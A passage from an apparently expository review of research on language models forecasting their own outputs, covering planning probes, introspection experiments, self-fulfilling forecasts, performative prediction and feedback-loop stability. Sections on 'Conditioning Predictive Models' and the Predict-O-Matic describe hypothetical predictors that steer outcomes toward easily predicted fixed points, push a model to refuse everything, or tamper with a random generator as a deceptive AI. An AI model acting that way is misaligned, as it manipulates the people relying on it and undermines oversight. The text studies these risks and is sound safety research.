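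Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar mechanisms in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that translate part of a model's computation into features meant to represent one concept each. They began with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" if it is about to write "accountant". Only the largest model reliably wrote "an" where it was needed, and the smallest two always wrote "a".

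Hanna and Ameisen then intervened on the features for the planned word. Setting the "accountant" features to zero made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases where the model had failed made it much more likely. Multiplying random features did not help. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", probably because the model writes "a" by default. The effects were much weaker when they froze all the other features, so the planned-word features seem to act mainly through intermediate features that promote the right article.

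In couplets, the forecast rhyme influenced the last word of the second line (forward planning) but had little effect on the words leading up to it (backward planning). At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for its rhyme and boosted those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming without intervention. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of the second line and checked whether the models produced the new rhyme more often after the words written under steering than after the original words. With the steering still on, the models produced it equally often after either. With the steering off, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, even after the words written under steering.

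A network can also contain an accurate forecast that it doesn't use. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the final rhyming word from activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, the probes did much better at the line break than at the start of the second line. On ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies.

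They then copied activations from a run with a different rhyme into the original run. In one test, the first line ended in "fright", and they replaced that word's activations with those from a version ending in "fear". The model continued "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they replaced the activations at one position in every layer. Each figure comes from 100 samples, 20 for each of five pairs of prompts.

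| Model | New rhyme after replacing the last word's activations | New rhyme after replacing the line break's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B clearly relied on the forecast at the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, components that copy information between positions. These heads carried the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the line break. In the other models, that last word apparently causes both the forecast at the line break and the eventual rhyme, so a probe can find an accurate forecast there even though the forecast doesn't cause the rhyme.

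The near-zero figures could understate the line break's influence, because the original last word was still available when the line break carried the new rhyme, and a model might follow the word when the two disagree. For Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui note that the forecast might influence the rhyme only when someone artificially inserts it. The experiment also covers only five pairs of prompts and one kind of text.

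Size alone doesn't seem to decide whether a model uses such a forecast. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering at the line break could change the rhyme in Gemma2 9B, an older and much smaller model than Gemma-3-27B, but not in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma2, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" was active both on those words and on the line break that followed them. The corresponding Llama feature was not active at the line break.

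### Words put in a model's mouth

A model's prediction of its next word can also affect what it writes later, even if someone else chooses that word. In one experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), Lindsey asked Claude models to read a sentence and name the word that came to mind. Lindsey then filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually said it was an accident.

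Lindsey then repeated the test but added an activation pattern for "bread" while the model read the sentence, before the forced answer. With this change, Claude Opus 4.1 said more often that it had chosen the word, and sometimes invented a reason for the choice. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word, or adding the "bread" pattern after the forced answer, did not have the same effect. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, though many of the other Claude models showed it to some degree.

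Lindsey supplied the word "bread", so the model's earlier activations could not have caused it, but they did affect the reply that followed. If those activations contained a forecast of the answer, the forecast helped cause what the model said about the answer. But they may not have contained one, because the added pattern could have made the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" looked like a reasonable answer when the model reconsidered it. Lindsey accepts that the model might draw on anything from its reading of the text to a finished prediction of its reply.

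In a companion experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations, then asked whether it noticed one. In about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the right concept before writing anything that could have revealed it. It reported none in 100 trials without injection. The injections did not make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions.

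Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the second experiment, which did not force answers, in two large open models using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4% to 54% of coherent replies and named the right concept in 1% to 14%. Llama 3.1 405B reported an injection in 4% to 32% and named the right concept in 1% to 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

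The wrong guesses suggest that the models detected something unusual without knowing what it was. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. If the models had partly recognized the injected concept, their mistakes should have been related to it. Some correct answers may also have come from the injection itself, which makes a model more likely to mention the concept.

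Some of the detection was probably a bias towards saying yes. At many layers, Qwen reported an injection as often when asked about another model as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better settings, it said yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some real detection remains at those layers. Such a detector might indicate that a model's activations are unusual, but it would be a poor way to forecast what the model will do.

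*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* tested how easily the prompt can mislead a model's self-reports. Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters predicted how they would answer if researchers steered them towards an emotion such as joy. Without examples in the prompt, the predictions were slightly closer to the answers the models gave under that steering. When the prompt included four examples of answers produced by steering towards a different emotion, the predictions moved closer to that emotion's answers. The shifts were small, with the largest, in Llama, about 14% of the possible range. This does not count directly against Lindsey's results, because the reporting model was not being steered and so had no altered state to read. It had to reason about a hypothetical, and the examples were the most obvious clue.

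Lindsey also found that models could strengthen an internal representation on request. When told to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, they represented "aquariums" more strongly than when told not to think about them. But the prompt named the concept, so the models did not have to find out anything about their own states.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, removed that clue. They told four open models to repeat one fixed sentence and maximize a score, without explaining the score. After each repetition, a probe measured a property of the model's activations, such as how positive they were, as a number from 0 to 100, which was added to the conversation. Over 50 turns, the model could in principle learn which internal changes raised its score. For comparison, some sessions reversed the score and others replaced it with a random number,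 which works like a swap test.

On film-review sentences, the probe's reading at the middle layer rose over the session with all three kinds of score, so the information in the score could not have caused most of the rise. Across the other datasets and layers, Aoki and colleagues found some statistically significant effects of the score, but these were small and inconsistent. Having the probe's reading in its input at every turn gave the model no reliable control over the state that the probe measured.

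## Forecasts that make themselves true

In the refusal example, forecasts of 30% and 45% led to refusal rates of 45% and 52.5%. These results fit the line r(f) = 0.30 + 0.5f. If other forecasts follow the same line, a forecast of 60% is correct, because it leads to a refusal rate of 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.60. A forecast that satisfies r(f) = f is a fixed point of the response function.

Not every fixed point is a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) defines a self-fulfilling prophecy roughly as a prediction that brings about its own truth. The 60% forecast fits that definition, because the model refuses only 30% of the time when it reads no forecast. If the model ignored forecasts and always refused 30% of the time, a 30% forecast would be a fixed point but would have no effect on the refusal rate. *Self Fulfilling/Refuting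 Prophecies*, a page on the online forum LessWrong, defines the term more loosely, to cover any prophecy that becomes more likely once someone makes it. By that definition, even the incorrect forecast of 30% counts, since it makes refusals more likely.

### When some forecast must be right

A refusal rate always lies between 0 and 1, so a forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 1 can't be too low. This means that r(f) − f is at least zero at f = 0 and at most zero at f = 1. If r is continuous (its graph has no jumps), the difference must equal zero for some f from 0 to 1, and that f is a fixed point.

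Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts that contain several probabilities. Suppose the forecast gives separate probabilities for a refusal, a partial answer and a full answer. The possible forecasts form a triangle, with each corner assigning probability 1 to one of the three outcomes, and the response function maps each point in the triangle to a point in the same triangle. If the function is continuous, the theorem guarantees that it maps at least one forecast to itself, but doesn't show how to find that forecast.

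The guarantee fails without continuity. Suppose the only possible forecasts are "refuse" and "comply", and the software always makes the model do the opposite of the forecast. Then both forecasts are wrong. In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, Levmore (2026) recalls the biblical story of Jonah, whose prediction that Nineveh would be destroyed led its inhabitants to repent, so the city survived. If Jonah had predicted that the city would survive, they might not have repented, and that prediction could have been wrong too.

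Forecasting a probability solves the problem if the model's response then changes gradually with the forecast. For example, if the forecast probability of refusal is f and the model refuses with probability 1 − f, a forecast of 50% is correct. The forecaster can also keep announcing single words, flipping a fair coin to choose between "refuse" and "comply". The model does the opposite each time, so every announcement is wrong, but it refuses half the time, which matches the odds of the coin.

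Even if the forecast can be a probability, there may be no accurate forecast when the model's response to it changes abruptly. Suppose the software makes the model refuse whenever the forecast probability of refusal is below 50% and comply otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong, because the actual refusal rate is 100% when the forecast is below 50% and zero when it is 50% or higher.

A real language model's refusal rate may not change continuously with the forecast. Under greedy decoding, a model either always refuses a given prompt or never does, apart from hardware noise, so its refusal rate can only jump between 0% and 100%. Even with sampling, "49%" and "51%" are different tokens, and the model may respond to them differently. Written forecasts also have limited precision, so the fixed point may lie between two of them. This matters little if the response is smooth and not too steep.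 If a one-point change in the forecast moves the refusal rate by at most L points, some whole-number percentage is within (1 + L)/2 points of the refusal rate it produces.

### Public and private predictions

Economists and political scientists worked out this result in the 1950s. At the time, some scholars doubted that anyone could correctly predict a social event in public, because people might hear the prediction and change what they do. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that correct public predictions could be possible for market prices, and Herbert Simon showed the same for election polls that year.

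*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out Grunberg and Modigliani's argument. A private prediction is one that nobody in the market hears. A public prediction P changes what suppliers expect, which changes the price p according to some function p = R(P). If R is continuous and bounded, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one public prediction comes true. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that public prediction is hard mainly because private prediction is hard.

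Palacio-Vera objects that to find the correct prediction, a forecaster has to know R, including how far suppliers will believe the prediction. The same difficulty arises with refusals. If the forecast in the prompt had half as much effect on the model, so that r(f) = 0.30 + 0.25f, the correct forecast would be 40% instead of 60%. The refusal rate when the model doesn't read the forecast is 30% in both cases, so a developer has to try several forecasts and measure the refusal rate with each.

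When pollsters adjust a poll for its effect on voters, the adjustment changes that effect. They need no further adjustment if they find a fixed point, a forecast that stays correct after voters react to it, but there can be more than one. According to a passage quoted in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, apparently from Simon's paper, there is always at least one correct forecast that leaves the winner unchanged, while other correct forecasts may lead to victory for the candidate who would otherwise have lost.

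Suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, or if the forecast were an exact tie. Each point the forecast is above or below 50% moves the vote two points in the same direction, within the limits of 0% and 100%. A forecast of 45% therefore lowers the candidate's vote by ten points, to 45%, so the candidate loses and the forecast comes true. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would also come true. Of the three, only the forecast of 100% keeps the original winner, and it raises the candidate's vote from 55% to 100%.

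### One correct forecast, several, or all of them

When a program mixes a forecast with the model's own behaviour, the number of correct forecasts depends on the mixing weight. If b is the unread probability of a refusal, arithmetic mixing gives

r(f) = (1 − λ)b + λf

The resulting rate differs from the forecast by r(f) − f = (1 − λ)(b − f). For any λ below 1, this is zero only when f = b, so the only correct forecast is the one that would be correct if the program didn't read it. At λ = 1, the error is zero for every f because the program matches whatever forecast it reads.

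When λ is large but below 1, there is still a single fixed point, but inaccurate forecasts can look accurate. With b = 0.30 and λ = 0.9, a forecast of 80% produces a refusal rate of 75%. Comparing the two shows an error of 5 points, although the forecast is 50 points above the 30% rate the model would have had without it.

An S-shaped response can have three fixed points. Take

r(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−8(f − 0.5)))

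which describes a model that tends to exaggerate whatever tendency it reads about. A forecast of 60% produces refusals 69% of the time, and a forecast of 40% produces them 31% of the time. At 50% the forecast is exactly right. Near the ends the curve flattens, because a rate can't go above 1 or below 0. A forecast of 90% is too low, since the model refuses 96% of the time, but a forecast of 99% is too high, since it refuses only 98% of the time. A second fixed point therefore lies between them, at about 0.979, and by symmetry a third lies at about 0.021.

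The response r(f) = 1 − f has one fixed point, at 0.5. Any continuous response that falls as the forecast rises has exactly one, because r(f) − f also falls and can cross zero only once. The same is true, for the same reason, of a rising response whose slope stays below 1, such as the line with slope 0.5 in the refusal example. A smooth response can have several fixed points only if its slope reaches 1 somewhere, so that a small change in the forecast changes the behaviour by at least as much.

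Palacio-Vera divides the people who produce these two kinds of response into "hermits" and "trackers". Hermits do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam. Trackers do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If everyone in a group is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public prediction can be correct even when no correct private prediction is possible. The forecaster's main difficulty is then getting people to believe the prediction.

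### Why accuracy cannot choose between them

Suppose a developer trains or selects a forecaster only for accuracy, and the response has several fixed points. The argument that accuracy can't settle which one the forecaster will give has four steps:

1. The developer judges each forecast against the behaviour that follows it.
2. At a fixed point, the probability of the behaviour equals the forecast, so the forecast has no error.
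3. This is true of every fixed point, including those that lead to very different behaviour.
4. Something other than accuracy must therefore decide between them, such as the forecaster's starting point, a quirk of its training or a deliberate choice by the developer.

The second step is weak because "no error" can mean two things. A forecast at a fixed point has no error in calibration, the match between forecast rates and actual rates. But developers usually score forecasts against individual outcomes, for example by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with a refusal counted as 1 and anything else as 0. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast f then has an average error of f(1 − f), because individual outcomes remain uncertain. With the S-shaped response, this error is 0.25 at the 50% fixed point but only about 0.021 at the two outer ones.

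Selecting fixed points by squared error therefore favours those where behaviour is most predictable. It still can't separate the two outer ones, where the model almost never refuses or almost always does, though the difference would matter a great deal to a user.

Squared error can even be lower for a forecast that is not a fixed point than for one that is. Under the same S-shaped response, a forecast of 100% produces refusals 98.2% of the time and has an average squared error of 0.018, which is lower than the error of the calibrated forecast of 97.9%. The slight exaggeration adds some error by making the forecast miscalibrated, but it removes more by making the behaviour more predictable.

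### Stable forecasts and best forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this difference in general. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For instance, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The theory concerns predictions about people and markets, but the mathematics also applies when a model predicts its own output.

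"Performative Prediction" distinguishes two kinds of good predictor. A performatively stable predictor has the lowest error of any predictor on the outcomes that result from its own use, so retraining it on those outcomes would leave it unchanged. A performatively optimal predictor has the lowest performative risk, which is a predictor's average loss on the outcomes it causes. This measure takes into account that a different predictor would have produced different outcomes.

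Their example is a biased coin. A visible feature X, equal to 1 or −1, shows which way the coin leans. The forecaster gives heads a probability of 1/2 + θX and has to choose θ. The true probability of heads is

1/2 + μX + εθX

where μ is the coin's own lean and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. With squared error, the stable choice is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). They are equal only if the forecast has no influence.

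The figures below are for a coin with X = 1, with μ and ε both set to 0.2. The top row is the forecast that would be right if nobody acted on it.

| Choice of θ | Forecast of heads | Resulting rate of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unread, μ | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.194 |
| Stable, μ/(1 − ε) | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.188 |
| Optimal, μ/(1 − 2ε) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

Only the stable forecast is calibrated. The optimal one is nearly 7 points too high, but it has the lowest error because it pushes the coin's probability further from 50%. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, and the outcome may be no better for anyone else.

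Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal predictors lie close together if outcomes respond only weakly to the predictor and the loss function is well behaved. In the coin example, reducing ε to 0.05 brings the two forecasts to 71.1% and 72.2%. When outcomes respond more strongly, stable predictors can be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) note in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. They develop methods that search for the optimum directly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, adds that a problem may have more than one stable point.

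A developer who wants an honest refusal display should aim for the stable forecast, because the optimal forecast would score better partly by making the model's refusals more extreme.

### A model that believes it is predicting itself

At λ = 1, every forecast comes true. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that the same could happen with an ordinary language model, without anyone adding a forecast to its input. They treat a language model as a predictor of text that exists somewhere in the world, usually written by someone else. But during generation the model reads its own earlier words, and it might infer that it wrote them. It would then be predicting its own next words, so whatever it produced would be a correct prediction.

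The aim of predicting correctly would no longer favour one output over another. The model's weights would still determine what it writes, so the result would depend on how the model happened to generalize from its training. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that it would be very hard to guarantee anything about what such a model would do.

Whether this happens depends on whether a model is better at recognizing its own text or at writing text indistinguishable from the real thing. Hubinger and colleagues expect recognition to be easier, because some things are easier to check than to produce. For example, it is easy to multiply two large primes and check that they give a certain number, but hard to find the primes from the number alone.

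As a sign that models draw such inferences, the researchers report an article about the future of AI that a GPT-3.5 model wrote at temperature 0 and attributed, at the end, to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author's name at the start of the article instead, the model gave the name Sophia. The model may have recognized the style of its own text, but attributions at the end of an article may also be more common when the author is an AI. Its training to follow instructions could also have made it more likely to call itself an AI. And the model could have guessed that an AI wrote the text without guessing that it was that AI.

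Developers could try to keep the model from finding out that it wrote the text, but Hubinger and colleagues doubt this would work, again because the model could easily recognize its own writing. They are more hopeful about a model that continues any text as if it had appeared on the internet, whoever wrote it. A model that only predicts itself is useless, so companies have a commercial reason to solve this problem.

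They worry more about a model that accounts for how its predictions change the world. Suppose investors ask it for a share price one year ahead and trade on the answer. If it predicts a fall, they sell and the price falls. Most of them might prefer a rise, but each is still better off selling once the prediction is out. A model that looked for accurate predictions could choose this fixed point (a prediction that comes true when people act on it), or another one, because the outcome is easy to predict, and predictable worlds are not generally good.

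Ordinary training gives no reason to expect this behaviour, but it doesn't prevent it either. When a model is trained on old text, its predictions can't change the text it has to predict, so training neither rewards nor penalizes it for taking its own influence into account. Hubinger and colleagues present no experiment on this point. In a chat model, the analogous risk would be a forecaster that makes the replies easier to forecast, for example by pushing the model to refuse everything.

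### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski explored the same problem in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story published on LessWrong in October 2019 about a machine that learns to predict anything as accurately as possible. An intern points out that if people act on the predictions, any of several could come true, and the machine will have to pick one somehow. A mathematician replies that an ordinary learning algorithm might never reach a self-fulfilling prediction, and could keep cycling between predictions instead.

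*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* lists other problems in the story. The machine might nudge the world towards outcomes that are easy to predict. People who bet on predictions would have the opposite incentive, to bet on something unlikely and then make it happen.

Two days after the story appeared, John_Maxwell (2019) argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that such a machine would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Its model of the world might include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic, but it would treat that machine like any other object, just as people have brains without automatically knowing how brains work. Knowing which prediction it was about to make would also "require time travel", because it would have to finish the prediction before using it.

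Commenters on the post challenged both claims. Evan Hubinger argued that training favours simple models, and that the simplest way for a network to model its own predictions is to reuse the machinery that makes them. Demski replied that the machine needn't have its exact prediction in advance, because it could learn to estimate it fairly well. Lukas Finnveden argued that if the machine trains on outcomes that its predictions have affected, training will favour versions that find fixed points, since their predictions come true. He agreed that the danger is probably absent if developers train the machine only on data it cannot affect and then stop training it.

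Demski also described how a fixed point could arise without any search for one. Suppose someone often asks the machine what they will do next and tends to follow its answer. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and its predictions become better suggestions. Over time, the person and the machine approach a fixed point.

In a follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell accepted that a machine with no special awareness of itself could still make self-fulfilling prophecies just because it believes that extremely accurate predictors exist.

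The experiments on self-forecasting address only part of this dispute. Binder and colleagues found a self-advantage on short answers, which fits Hubinger's suggestion that the same machinery can serve both purposes. But their tests didn't give the forecast to the model that answered, so they don't show whether a model would adjust a forecast to account for the forecast's own effect.

### Forecasting the unread case

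One proposed fix is to ask only for unread forecasts, which predict what the model would output if it didn't see the forecast. These can't make themselves true because they can't influence the output they describe. The probes of Kortukov and colleagues already make such forecasts, since they were trained on unsteered completions.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss a version in which people commit in advance to ignoring the predictor's answer whenever a random number generator produces a certain value, then ask it to predict what happens in that case. They object that ignoring a powerful predictor is odd, so the predictor might treat a deceptive AI that has tampered with the generator as the most likely explanation. They also object that other AI systems might predict its answer and act on it, so the answer would still affect what happens even if no person read it. They are therefore pessimistic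 about this approach, and slightly more hopeful about asking for predictions of worlds that contain no powerful AI.

These objections mostly don't apply to forecasts of a chat model's refusal rate. A developer can withhold the forecast from the model in a random share of conversations and train the forecaster only on those. If that share is only 5%, 4,600 requests of the same kind would supply the 230 or so forecast-free replies needed for a standard error of 3 percentage points.

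The harder problem is that an unread forecast, like the 30% in the refusal example, can stop being correct once it affects the outcome. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* describes this happening with a forecast of the Ebola epidemic. In summer 2014, the forecast projected up to 1.4 million cases by early 2015 if nobody intervened further. The actual number was far lower, partly because the forecast helped trigger an international response. The forecast may still have been right about what would have happened without that response, but nobody could observe that. A developer, by contrast, can have a model answer the same request again with the forecast removed.

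Hubinger and colleagues also consider asking the model only about the past, which its predictions cannot change. But the model still has the information that it exists, and it might make every past it describes consistent with that fact. If similar models make predictions in the period it describes, it might also treat their predictions as copies of its own and search for a prediction that would make itself true for all of them.

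### Training without reward for influence

A developer can instead let the forecast affect the outcome but give the forecaster no credit for the effect. Demski's essay *Partial Agency* discusses this idea under the names "myopia" and "stop-gradients". Neural network training computes how the error would change if the network's output changed slightly, and a stop-gradient leaves one path of influence out of that calculation.

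For squared error, the full calculation gives the slope

2(f − r(f)) + r′(f)(1 − 2f)

where r′(f) is the slope of the response function. The first term measures how far the forecast is from the rate it produces. The second is the effect of the forecast on how predictable the behaviour is. A stop-gradient removes the second term, so training comes to rest only where f = r(f). In the coin example, it leads to the stable forecast of 75% instead of the optimal one of 83.3%.

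This cure removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it doesn't choose between fixed points. With the S-shaped response, forecasts of 2%, 50% and 98% all bring the remaining term to zero, although repeated updates won't settle at every one of them. The cure also doesn't prevent the outcome in Demski's example, where a person follows the machine's suggestions, because no step in that process rewards the machine for its influence.

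It is also hard to account for every way a prediction can affect the outcome. It can act through the people who read it, through other AI systems that anticipate it, or by changing which questions people ask next. Hubinger and colleagues call a predictor consequence-blind if its predictions are made without accounting for these effects. They find it unclear whether ordinary training would produce such a predictor, or how a developer could make one more likely. A refusal forecast in a prompt can act in fewer ways, and the software can record most of them. But the forecaster may share weights with the model it describes, in which case training the forecaster directly changes the model's behaviour, as Blandfort and Pawar found.

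### Prediction and intention

Philosophers have considered the case of a person who will do whichever act they predict. If they predict that they will go for a walk, they will go, and if they predict that they will stay at home, they will stay. Their prediction looks much like a decision, and the question is whether it is an intention.

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe contrasts "I am going to be sick", which is usually a prediction, with "I am going to take a walk", which usually expresses an intention. A prediction rests on evidence that something will happen, while an intention rests on reasons for doing it. She imagines a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match what the man bought, the record is wrong, but if the man's list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he bought. On this view, a prediction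 based only on evidence is not an intention, even if it causes the act.

Paul Grice, in *Intention and Uncertainty* (1971), argues that someone who intends to do something must believe that they will do it. He asks what could justify this belief. If it rests on evidence about the person's habits, it seems to be an ordinary forecast and leaves nothing to decide, but if it rests on their wish to do the act, it seems to be wishful thinking. Grice's solution is to separate willing from believing. The person wills the act and believes that willing it will lead them to do it.

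David Velleman, in *Practical Reflection* (1989), accepts that an intention is a kind of self-fulfilling belief. He argues that people want to understand what they are doing, and that this inclines them to do what they expect to do. Someone who knows this is free to adopt any of several beliefs about their next act, because whichever they adopt will come true. Holding the belief is itself evidence that the act will follow, so it isn't wishful thinking.

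Rae Langton objects in *Intention as Faith* (2004) that this evidence comes too late. Before I form the belief, I have no more evidence that I will walk than that I will stay at home. Choosing either belief is then a leap of faith, like that of William James's mountaineer, who has to believe he can jump across a gap in order to manage it. Velleman can reply that the belief will be true and supported by evidence as soon as I hold it, but so would the belief that I will stay at home if I held that instead.

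## When repeated feedback is stable and when it is not

A system may never reach a correct closed-loop forecast, even if one exists. Suppose a program measures the refusal rate that follows each forecast and uses that rate as the next forecast. In the refusal example, where r(f) = 0.30 + 0.5f, the forecasts are 30%, 45%, 52.5% and about 56%, and they continue to approach 60%, the only forecast that matches the refusal rate it produces.

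### The slope test

The distance to 60% halves in every round, from 30 points to 15 to 7.5, because the response function has a slope of 0.5. More generally, near any fixed point f* of a smooth response function r, a forecast that misses f* by a small amount d produces a rate that misses it by about r′(f*) × d, and that rate becomes the next forecast. The slope r′(f*) is the gain of the loop. If its size is below 1, errors shrink and the fixed point attracts nearby forecasts, and if its size is above 1, errors grow and the fixed point repels them. At exactly 1, the slope alone doesn't determine whether errors shrink or grow.

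The S-shaped response from earlier has a slope of 2 at its middle fixed point and about 0.17 at the outer two. A forecast of exactly 50% would keep coming true, but a forecast of 51% leads to 52%, then 54%, 58%, 65%, 77%, 90% and 96%, and ends near 98%. A start at 49% ends near 2%. All three fixed points are calibrated, but repeated updating moves away from the middle one unless it starts exactly there, and the starting forecast determines which outer one it approaches.

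When the slope is negative, a forecast that is too high produces a rate that is too low, and the next forecast errs in the opposite direction. Take r(f) = 1.5 − 2f, kept between 0 and 1, which has its fixed point at 50%. Starting from 51%, the forecasts run 48%, 54%, 42%, 66%, 18%, and then alternate between 100% and 0% forever. Moving the forecast only halfway to the measured rate would stop this, because each step would then multiply the error by the average of 1 and the slope, here −0.5. Half steps would not stabilize a process with a slope of 2, because the average is 1.5 and the error still grows.

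Text loops can also fall into two-step cycles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase sentences, then paraphrase the results, for 15 rounds. The wordings came to alternate between two groups. In one example, GPT-4o-mini switched between "serves as a safeguard" and "acts as a protection". The researchers scored each model by how closely its texts resembled those from two rounds earlier, with 1 meaning identical. Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86.

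A text that had stopped changing would also score highly, so the better evidence for a cycle is that texts two rounds apart were more alike than consecutive ones. The cycle persisted when Wang and colleagues switched at random between four prompts, and when they alternated between four models. They also report cycles in other tasks, including a score of 0.87 for translating back and forth, but that task alternates between two languages by design. None of these texts is a forecast, and the study measured no slopes, so it shows only that a model reading its own output can oscillate.

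### How a small bias grows

Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose the program uses arithmetic mixing, so that r(f) = (1 − λ)b + λf, where b is the unread refusal rate. The gain is λ, which is below 1 unless the forecast has all the weight. Now suppose the forecaster looks at the latest refusal rate x and always reports it ε too high. The next rate is

(1 − λ)b + λ(x + ε)

The first round adds λε to the baseline. The second passes on a share λ of that excess and adds another λε, and so on, for a total of λε(1 + λ + λ² + …). The rate therefore settles at

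b + λε/(1 − λ)

With b = 0.30 and ε = 0.05, this is 0.35 at λ = 0.5 and 0.75 at λ = 0.9. The same five-point error raises the refusal rate by 5 points in the first system and 45 in the second.

At λ = 0.9, neither the forecasts nor a short test would reveal much of the problem. The forecast settles at 80%, which, as in the earlier example, looks only 5 points too high because the refusal rate itself has risen to 75%. That rise is slow. The refusal rate is only 34.5% after the first round, and the remaining distance to 75% takes between six and seven rounds to halve. At still larger weights, the forecast reaches its upper limit. At λ = 0.95, it stays at 100%, and the model refuses 96.5% of the time.

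Random errors that average zero do less damage. In this linear loop, they don't change the average rate, but they make the rate fluctuate around that average. At λ = 0.9, the standard deviation of the rate is about twice that of the individual errors.

### Blends that lose their proportions

Soft inputs create this kind of loop inside the model, because each blend of token vectors helps determine the next. In *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, Backour (2026) worked out how a blend of two tokens changes over many steps. The analysis covers next-token predictions fed back as vectors, not predictions of behaviour such as refusal.

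Let w be A's share of the blend. Backour replaces it with u = 2w − 1, which is 1 for pure A, −1 for pure B and 0 for an even blend. When the model reads pure A, it gives A's continuation some log-odds Δ_A over B's, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. When it reads pure B, the log-odds are Δ_B. Two quantities summarize these numbers:

L = (Δ_A − Δ_B)/2 and b = (Δ_A + Δ_B)/2

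The coupling L measures how strongly the two inputs favor different continuations. The field b measures how strongly both favor the same one, and is unrelated to the baseline refusal rate b above.

Suppose the network handles blends perfectly linearly. The log-odds for a blend are then the weighted average wΔ_A + (1 − w)Δ_B, which equals b + Lu. Converting these log-odds back to probabilities gives the next blend:

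u′ = tanh((b + Lu)/2)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function whose values lie between −1 and 1. When b = 0, the even blend is a fixed point with slope L/2, so it attracts if L is below 2 and repels if L is above 2.

At L = 4 and b = 0, each input favours its own continuation by about 55 to 1. A 60/40 blend of A and B becomes 69/31, then 82/18, 93/7 and 97/3. The update follows the same S-shaped curve as the refusal response, with w in place of f. Repeating it soon loses the information that B started with a 40% share.

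Below the threshold, the blend moves toward 50/50 and loses its original proportions. At L = 1, a 70/30 blend becomes 60/40 and then 55/45, while a 30/70 blend becomes 40/60 and then 45/55. After ten steps the two are practically identical. Even at L = 2, a 70/30 blend drifts to about 64/36 in ten steps because tanh is slightly curved.

In a real model, L changes with every new word, and Backour proves versions of both results for this case. If b is zero and L never falls below some minimum above 2, the leading token keeps its lead, and its share eventually reaches at least the level that a constant L at that minimum would produce, which is about 98% for a minimum of 4. If L never exceeds some maximum L_max below 2, the influence of the starting blend shrinks by a factor of L_max/2 or less at each step. A persistent b can still keep u away from zero, by at most |b|/(2 − L_max). As in the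 bias formula, a small constant b has a larger effect as the gain approaches 1.

Backour measured L and b in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, two small open models. The 1,000 prompts included questions such as whether something is heavy or light, with a blend of "lead" and "feather" in place of its name. Backour continued the pure-A and pure-B versions separately for 50 steps each, always taking the most probable token, and blended only their final log-odds. In both models L was mostly above 2, and b was much smaller. Blends that began just above and just below one half quickly moved to opposite ends.

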